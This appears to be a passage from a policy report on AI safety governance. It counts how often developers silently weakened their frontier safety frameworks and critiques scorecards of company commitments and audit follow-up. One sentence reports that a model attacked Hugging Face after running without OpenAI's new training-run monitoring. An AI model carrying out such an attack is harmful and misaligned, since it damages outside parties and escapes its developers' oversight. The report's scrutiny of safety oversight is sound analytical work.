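For eight of the twelve traced pairs of versions, the developer gave an account of the changes. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (26% to 35%).

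| Revision | Material changes | Items in the account | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened or removed, among existing commitments that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 11 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 3 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 12 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 3 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
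| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 7 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 6 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 3 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| **All eight** | **392** | | **64%** | **30%** | **78%** |

Longer explanations did not make revisions much easier to follow. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent under the strict rule. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words, and 48% of the changes were silent. Accounts with more separate items tended to have a lower share of silent changes under the strict rule (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for length in words), though eight revisions are too few to establish the pattern. Zhu also expected itemised changelogs to leave out fewer changes than prose announcements. The strict rates were 61% for changelogs and 70% for prose, a gap that could easily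 be due to chance.

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed. This figure excludes the 173 commitments they added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. Counting them all this way is generous to the developers, since a new commitment can be as slight as a statement that the company "may" do something.

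Developers announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict rule, which counts vaguely described changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%. Most of the gap therefore comes from developers describing weakenings vaguely more often. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, in which an organisation displays one set of rules and works by another, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes.

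Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good example of such vagueness, which SaferAI had also picked out. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 the company compared it only with "historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but outsiders could now tell less precisely when a model would cross the threshold. xAI made a similar change in June 2026. It had promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and it replaced this number with a general description of acceptable risk.

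### What happened to promises about outside testers

Commitments on third-party involvement matter most to the evaluators whose advice this report follows, because they determine whether a developer has to give outsiders access. This is also the smallest category, with 20 material changes. Of the 17 that came with an account, ten were silent by the strict rule (59%) and seven by the lenient rule (41%). With so few cases, the strict rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%.

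OpenAI wrote in the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework that it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release "warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". This change is not among the twelve items in version 2's change log.

Anthropic moved a plan for independent security audits out of its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0. The older text called for periodic tests by "industry-renowned" red-teamers. The closest passage Zhu could find is in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Some form of outside check survives, but a reader could not tell from Anthropic's announcement where to find it.

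### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did the repeat runs and second coding that Zhu used to check reliability. These checks would not detect a bias that Claude models share. Anthropic makes Claude, and its two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The main result, at least, does not depend on those revisions, since the strict rate for the other developers alone is 66%.

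The models' judgments of whether a change was material matched Zhu's almost perfectly. On whether it was announced, two further models scored only 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. The disagreements were mostly over whether a change was announced or partially announced. On the sample the two models coded, they lowered the strict rate only from 58% to 52% with one model and 55% with the other.

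When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments and reclassified many from silent to partially announced, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The safest reading is that developers clearly announce only about a third of material changes, but how many of the rest they partially announce depends heavily on who classifies them.

The rate of silent changes also depends on what counts as one change. If a developer announces one of three changes in a section, counting by commitment makes two-thirds of them silent. Counting by section treats all three as a single announced change, so none are silent. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

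Two of the eight revisions, Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's version 2, account for 43% of the changes. In seven of the eight, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings, but OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings to compare and three others had only four each. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety standards in another industry, so it is unknown whether 64% is unusual.

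The rates also leave out changes made without a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced the file but kept the old label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from its scope statement, so its framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones.

The main limitation of these measurements is that they cover only the text of the frameworks, and a company's practice can differ from its text. OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside access in April 2025, but within months it invited METR and others to criticise its gpt-oss testing. A company's practice can also become stricter before it updates its policy. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing. The model that attacked Hugging Face had run without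 this monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A framework's text can also fall behind the developer's models. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Version 2 contains little guidance on such a model beyond a rule to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

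### Four changes and how developers announced them

| Change | The developer's account | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its promise to pause alone (2026) | A long public explanation | Announced |
| OpenAI ordinarily exempts models derived from a less dangerous one (2025) | Not in the change log | Silent |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards after a competitor's release (2025) | Item 11 of the change log | Announced |
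| xAI replaces its commitment to external red-team testing of safeguards (2025) | None | No changelog |

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay as needed only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor.

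Anthropic gave its reasons on the day of the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to build.

Zhu counts the removal of the pause as announced, but Anthropic had already replaced the original pause sentence in version 2.0 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account. In version 3.0, Anthropic announced the biggest change prominently but, by the strict rule, did not announce 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it gave a new schedule for its risk reports but did not say that it had dropped an older requirement for a full assessment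 after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Announcing one change clearly can make readers less likely to look for others.

In footnote 6 of version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI writes that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". Distilling means training one model on another's outputs, and quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. The exemption doesn't apply if there is reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable.

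There is a good case for this rule, since a compressed copy of a fairly harmless model is unlikely to be dangerous. But fine-tuning can produce an unexpected gain in ability, and testing is one of the main ways to discover it. Readers might have accepted OpenAI's reasoning if the company had pointed out the change. Instead, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the new version as having a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements". OpenAI did head its change log "key changes" and did not claim that it was complete. At the time, thezvi noticed the gaps and told others, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, not to rely on the log.

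Section 4.3 of version 2 of its safety framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Zhu codes this change as announced because of item 11 in the change log, which is generous. In that item, OpenAI wrote that it would "outline our approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company released a dangerous system. Someone who read only this item might think that OpenAI was promising to keep its safeguards. With wording like this, it is understandable that Zhu's coders disagreed about which changes were announced and which were only partially announced.

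OpenAI was more direct about other changes. It listed and explained the removal of persuasion from the framework and its decision to give safety drills a lower priority. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as better organised than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because it says so little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with wording that Zhu rates as weaker because of who does the testing. Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file and removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not count this edit as material.

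xAI made 88 material changes across its four traced revisions, and Zhu could find no account of any of them. The company weakened or removed 43 commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22. A developer that doesn't announce its changes gets no credit for the improvements, and readers can find them only by repeating the whole comparison.

### A change eight days before release

Anthropic published a redline of its May 14, 2025 revision, so none of the changes were unannounced. The timing of the revision still caused a dispute.

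Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These included a security standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Until May, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats this standard covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

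Critics replied that the change might be large. The excluded group included any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and Anthropic did not say how many people this was. Outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that does not cover insiders may also protect less well against outsiders. The timing made critics wonder whether Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard. They had no evidence that Anthropic had broken its policy, and the company could have used temporary measures until the new text took effect.

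Anthropic argued that theft of the weights was a small part of the risk it was guarding against, because an amateur who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to steal a model to get it. Critics replied that someone else might steal the model for its commercial value and let it spread.

A more general defence was that a company learns most about a risk as it gets close, so an honest company might well conclude at the last moment that its earlier standard was too strict. That is true, but outsiders can't tell such a company from one that lowers its standard because it is about to miss it. Publishing a policy early also gives people a chance to object, which they lose if the company changes the policy just before applying it. A short public comment period would have preserved that chance. Readers therefore need enough notice to respond, as well as a record of what changed.

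### When it is better to revise a promise

Safety frameworks need to change, because developers wrote the first versions before they knew what the models would be able to do, and some of the rules turned out badly. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff had used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. Under Zhu's rules, a longer interval counts as a weaker commitment, but it may produce better evidence.

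GovAI considers three options that Anthropic had in 2026. It could have honoured its pause commitment and fallen behind less careful companies. It could have kept the commitment but used an escape clause in the old policy, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. That would have rewarded the company for arguing that it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered something else. GovAI prefers the last option because it thinks being honest about limits is better than making promises a company won't keep.

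Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement, because a company that must pause after crossing a threshold has a reason to decide that it has not crossed it. Anthropic says it wants to be able to describe high risks openly, and its new risk reports may make that easier. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company weakened its plans for future models by moving a standard for security against state hackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

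thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that an open change was better than a quiet breach later. But he argues that Anthropic still broke promises on which people had relied. He quotes an employee who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and he reports that others had described the policy as binding. GovAI puts more weight on the escape clause, which made every commitment conditional in principle, though it accepts that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes both points. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should be held accountable for having made the promise.

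It is probably right to separate whether the new policy is wiser, which depends on the risks and on what competitors do, from whether Anthropic treated people fairly, which depends on what it had led them to expect. The defence of honest revision applies only to changes that readers find out about, so it covers what Anthropic did with the pause but not the changes in the same document that Anthropic did not mention.

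Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the explanation. GovAI worries about this, since many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### A duty to explain or a duty to list

The duties that California and the European Union place on revisions do not require a developer to list every change.

| | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must provide | The changed framework and a justification | The updated framework and a changelog of how and why it changed |
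| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material modification | Five business days |
| Regular review | | At least every twelve months |

An honest justification can still leave readers unable to tell what changed. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, stops testing its two small models. It could write that it has "focused testing on the systems that matter most, in light of experience". This gives a reason but doesn't say which models it no longer tests. A list of changes would include an entry such as "Section 2: we no longer test small models before release (weaker)". The EU's changelog requirement comes closer to this, but Zhu argues that a developer could satisfy it with a general statement about a class of changes.

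Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic showed that this is practical in July 2026, when it published a redline and a numbered list of five changes for version 3.4. One change reduced internal sharing of unredacted risk reports, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Another improved public disclosure by requiring public reports to show where the company has removed material.

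There is no sign yet that California's law has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and developers may have needed time to adjust. xAI made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. The statute does not define a material modification, so whether that revision needed a justification is a legal question.

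Requiring developers to list changes would also have problems. The developer would still decide which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened the framework, and Zhu's experience suggests that even careful readers disagree about this. A company could also hide an important change among dozens of trivial ones. A redline, which marks the differences between two versions, would leave less to the developer's discretion. But after a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, when readers would most need a list of changes, it would mark almost every line.

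The duty might also fail to cover the more ambitious policies that companies publish voluntarily. Anthropic meets its legal obligations mainly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a separate governance framework with its own section on managing changes. A company could list every edit to its legal document while saying little about changes to its voluntary policy. Even for its compliance framework, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't confirm that the changelog it publishes is complete.

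California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer. A complete list of changes would let regulators see when companies cut commitments for this reason, though it wouldn't prevent the cuts. The AI Office could start compiling such a list without a new law by comparing the updates it already receives.

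## Scorecards that track company commitments and repeat advice

Comparing two versions of a framework shows only how a developer's promises have changed. Scorecards are meant to assess how good the promises were to begin with and whether the developer kept them. The scorer breaks each promise into smaller items, decides what evidence would satisfy each one, and adds up the marks. The total makes companies easy to compare, but it doesn't show many of the scorer's choices.

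### From a promise to a mark

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitment to protect unreleased model weights into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They divided the other seven commitments in the same way, which gave 30 items for each company and 480 marks in all. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the item. Two of the researchers marked everything separately and agreed on 363 marks (76%). The whole team settled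 the rest.

Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can therefore get a "yes" on this item for doing something for children, even if its products are not safe for them.

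Adding up the marks also makes some promises count more than others. Public reporting has seven items and the protection of model weights has three. A company that met every item except those three would still score 90%, despite the risk that someone could steal its most dangerous model.

### What the White House signatories had done by the end of 2024

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%). One passage of the study also lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%, but the item-by-item results put them at 80% and 73%, and only these lower figures fit the published averages.

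Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three items. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that didn't make such content.

A company can score low without having broken a promise. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which the commitments may not have covered. Apple also had only about five months to act, while the other companies had at least 15.

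### How a yes-or-no mark hides partial adoption

The commitment on red teaming lists five areas that companies should test:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking
- the use of tools and control of physical systems
- self-replication
- societal risks such as bias

Wang and colleagues gave the point for coverage only to companies that had tested all five, which were Anthropic and OpenAI.

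Amazon had described several rounds of red teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. They found no relevant evidence at all for Adobe. Both companies therefore scored zero for coverage, although Amazon had adopted part of the recommendation and Adobe may have adopted none of it.

If each area earned a fifth of a point, a company that tested four of the five would get 0.8 instead of zero. That would show partial adoption better, but it would treat every area as equally important, so a company that skipped only biological weapons would score the same as one that skipped only bias. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no marks because they are simpler and leave less room for subjective judgement. They also published their reasons for every mark, so readers can see how Amazon's zero differs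 from Adobe's.

### What the companies said in reply

A zero can also mean that a company acted but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories in December 2024 what they had done. They replied in January 2025, after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence. Schrantz (2025), who replied for Amazon, wrote that the company had tested its newest models in-house across a range of threats and had developed red-teaming methods with other companies that had expertise in areas such as biological weapons and deception by models. The reply describes more than the evidence behind Amazon's score of zero did, but it still doesn't mention self-replication.

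Inflection AI's reply to the Brennan Center differs more sharply from its scores. Wang and colleagues gave it zero for protecting model weights, but Inflection said it encrypted its weights and let only vetted staff handle them. It also said it had no formal watermarking system, yet it scored 100% for labelling AI-generated content. It probably got full marks there because it made no sound or images.

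Inflection met 11 of the 30 items, or 37%. Leaving out the four labelling items as irrelevant would lower its score to 7 of 26, or 27%. Keeping them and accepting its reply as proof of two of the three items on model weights would raise the score to 13 of 30, or 43%. The reply is unverified, but it shows why a zero on those three items doesn't prove that the weights were unprotected.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, replied that most of the commitments addressed companies that build foundation models, which was not its main business. It scored zero on protecting model weights, though it had few to protect, whereas a company with no images to label got full marks for labeling. The 17% average for protecting weights therefore partly reflects how many signatories had little to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting future commitments to each company's role.

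Companies can also give themselves too much credit by reinterpreting a commitment. Meta said that publishing details of its models met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

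Google's reply addressed the eight commitments one by one, and Anthropic keeps a public web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Both formats make a substitution easier to notice than Amazon's general statement does, though neither proves that a company did what it promised.

### SaferAI's marks for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve companies only on what they had promised in their frameworks, whereas Wang and colleagues scored what companies reported doing. SaferAI used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked each on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

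The scale gives credit for partial adoption, but companies can get the same mark for different shortcomings. For example, a company could score 25% for a detailed promise about a few models or a vague promise about all of them. SaferAI published its reasons and a suggested improvement for each mark, so its appendix serves as a list of up to 780 recommendations.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

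SaferAI then calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best promise anyone had made on each criterion:

ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × highest mark any company received)

The result was 54%, three times the median. The scorecard's four parts carry equal weight, so the overall ceiling is the average of the four ceilings below.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
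|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The ceiling is good evidence that companies could promise more. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety policy. Most companies in the study had neither, though nothing obvious prevents a company from having both. A company that says these arrangements are impractical has to explain why a competitor could commit to them.

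The ceiling, which combines the highest mark on each criterion, is weaker evidence that one company could do everything at once. If one company promises only frequent tests and scores 80% and 0% on two criteria, while another promises only strict security and scores 0% and 80%, each averages 40% and the ceiling is 80%. But a single company might not have the resources for both. Some promises may also be easy to make because nobody expects the company to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers, and SaferAI notes that such companies may be under less pressure to follow through.

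SaferAI took every promise at face value, including xAI's promise to share evaluation results, although xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The ceiling also uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so it will tend to include any marks that SaferAI set too generously.

In other respects the ceiling is too low, because companies sometimes do things that none of them has promised. All twelve frameworks scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Yet in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish a report that they had no right to approve, although they could redact their own information.

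Of the four parts, governance has the highest ceiling and the widest gap, so it is where companies could improve most by copying arrangements that already exist. The ceiling for analysing risks is only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet has a good method to copy. A company that ignores advice on governance therefore has less excuse than one that fails to set a precise limit on risk.

### Which companies kept the Seoul promise

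SaferAI chose these twelve companies because they had published a safety framework, as they had promised to do by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and others signed later. SaferAI names six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It doesn't account for IBM and Samsung, which were among the original 16.

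The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a more current record, with an indicator for the Seoul commitments and evidence up to June 3, 2026. It covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not, two years after the summit.

Neither scorecard tracks every signatory on all eight Seoul commitments. Publishing a framework is the easiest commitment to check, but with a yes-or-no mark, Cohere's framework, which SaferAI scored at 8%, would get the same result as Anthropic's. The index also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments, which one of its reviewers dismissed as "generic".

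### The AI Safety Index as a series of recommendations

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is more useful than the other scorecards for tracing advice because the institute publishes a new edition about every six months. Independent experts grade each company in six areas, and the institute adds recommendations for each company. The index doesn't record what happened to earlier recommendations, so readers have to compare the lists themselves. The table follows five items from the December 2025 edition to July 2026.

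| Advice in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta should answer the institute's survey | Meta answered it | Adopted |
| Meta should make its risk assessments broader and more rigorous | More internal and external tests, but none for manipulation | Partly adopted |
| Anthropic should replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk | Almost the same request | Repeated |
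| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek should publish whistleblower policies | The same request | Repeated |
| OpenAI should do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users, and be less adversarial towards alleged victims | No such request | Dropped by the institute |

Meta's survey answers gave the graders information that it had not published, including details of its whistleblower policy. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". But the number was still five in 2026, because xAI stopped answering when Meta started.

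Meta's grade for risk assessment rose from D to D+. The July list no longer includes a request for broader assessments, though the graders still noticed that tests for manipulation were missing. Someone who read only the list might conclude that Meta had done everything the institute asked.

The institute repeated its advice on measurable thresholds to OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as to Anthropic. This time it also asked OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

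Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It says its tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and even the highest score SaferAI gave for this part was low, which suggests that other companies have the same problem. The defence is weaker for OpenAI, which told METR that it already had thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

By July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, had published their whistleblower policies. The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identical lists of three recommendations, although its December lists for them had differed. Advice this general makes it harder to notice a company's partial progress.

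The institute dropped its recommendation to OpenAI about psychological harm, although the problem had not gone away. In the same edition, it added an indicator for serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and the graders discussed a lawsuit over a user's death. The institute also dropped its advice that Google DeepMind should do more about psychological harm and consider distancing itself from Character.AI, a chatbot company, but it still cited lawsuits against Character.AI.

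The institute made another request vaguer. In December it had asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state laws on AI safety. In July it asked them only to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. An outsider could check whether a company met the December request by looking at its record on particular bills, but would have more trouble judging whether a policy position matches a general commitment to safety.

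Some of the institute's new recommendations were to undo recent changes. It told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from pause commitments, which was also the main subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can therefore have more unmet recommendations than before even if it refused none of the old ones.

### Whether the advice caused the changes

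When the institute published its December 2025 edition, Anthropic had already promised to release its whistleblower policy soon. Anthropic later published the policy, which shows that it kept its promise but not that the index influenced the company.

The institute had also advised Anthropic in December to involve "uncensored and credibly independent external evaluators". METR had already published a critical review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and it published more in spring 2026. The later reviews look like partial adoption of the advice, since Anthropic kept a right to veto them. The July 2026 list no longer includes the request, although one grader still complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

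The law is another possible cause. The institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

The change the institute most plausibly influenced is Meta's decision to answer the survey, because the institute ran the survey and the index gives credit for taking part. Answering was also one of the least demanding things the institute asked for. Its influence on the more important changes is less clear, because regulators, other evaluators and the companies' own staff may also have wanted them.

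### Why the grades can move on their own

The grades are a less reliable sign of progress than the recommendations. The table gives the overall scores of six companies. The July 2025 figures come from an earlier edition by the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
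| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. The overall score is the average of six areas, so a fall of one grade step (about 0.3) in one area lowers the overall score by about 0.05. A slightly stricter view of one area would therefore be enough to explain OpenAI's lower grade. One sentence in that edition still lists its grade as C+.

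Larger changes in scores are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half. The institute told DeepSeek to publish a safety framework in both December and July, and each time gave it an F for frameworks. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in July 2026 even though its grade there had fallen from B to C+. Its practices may have become worse, or the graders may have begun to expect more from companies with more capable models.

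The institute increased the number of indicators from 35 to 37 between the last two editions, adding serious incidents and military use to the current harms area. Experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and they don't all grade every area. Two of the eight experts from December left the panel, and one new member joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the scores using only the six experts who served on both panels.

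## What government audit offices find when they check on their recommendations

Lists of advice to AI developers tend to be short. METR's list on gpt-oss had 17 items, while the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued 1,833 recommendations in fiscal 2025 alone. GAO staff check every year what has happened to earlier recommendations, and GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 states that agencies had fully carried out 77% of those made five years before. The Australian National Audit Office checks recommendations that agencies describe as implemented, and has found that about a quarter are only partly done or not done at all.

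An AI developer can stop inviting an evaluator, but a federal agency can't end its relationship with GAO. These rates therefore probably show what happens to advice when the reviewer is sure to come back.

### How GAO closes a recommendation

An agency can agree with a GAO recommendation, agree with part of it or disagree. Whatever the agency answers, GAO keeps the recommendation open for as long as it remains valid and unfinished, even if the agency has done half the work. An archived page from GAO's database lists two statuses for closed recommendations, "Closed-implemented" and "Closed-not implemented".

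GAO staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year. They must verify what the agency reports, which may mean interviewing officials, reading documents, checking the agency's databases or asking its inspector general (its internal auditor). Before a recommendation counts as implemented, a senior executive on the audit team and GAO's quality assurance office both review the evidence. The agency therefore doesn't decide whether it has implemented a recommendation, whereas OpenAI itself listed METR's request for clear criteria as carried out. But GAO also has an interest in the result, since it publishes the implementation rate as a measure of its own performance.

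Recommendations can be closed without being implemented for very different reasons. In September 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 767 recommendations from GAO and its own inspector general that had been open for more than a year. HHS also lists 26 that closed unimplemented during the fiscal year. The department had disagreed with some of these, while others had become obsolete because of the passage of time, changes to a programme or new guidance from the White House budget office.

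A year earlier, HHS had reported 782 long-open recommendations and 52 closed without implementation. Over the next year, the backlog fell by 15, but 26 recommendations were closed without being implemented, so a shorter list doesn't show that the department acted on more advice. A 2019 law requires every federal agency to publish a list of such recommendations with its budget request. Three years after the law took effect, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that few agencies fully complied.

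### What the 77% measures

GAO calculates its rate from a cohort, which is all the recommendations issued in one fiscal year. Until fiscal 2025, it counted the recommendations that agencies had fully implemented by the end of the fourth year after that. Since then, it has waited five years. The second column below is derived from GAO's definitions.

| Fiscal year of the rate | Year GAO issued the recommendations | Years allowed | Fully implemented |
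|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, a year apart. The rate in the last column rose between them because agencies had longer to finish, so it doesn't show that agencies slipped in 2024 and recovered in 2025. Judging whether they handled the next cohort better would require the share of the 2021 recommendations that they had implemented by September 2025, but GAO's table of annual measures gives only the five-year figure.

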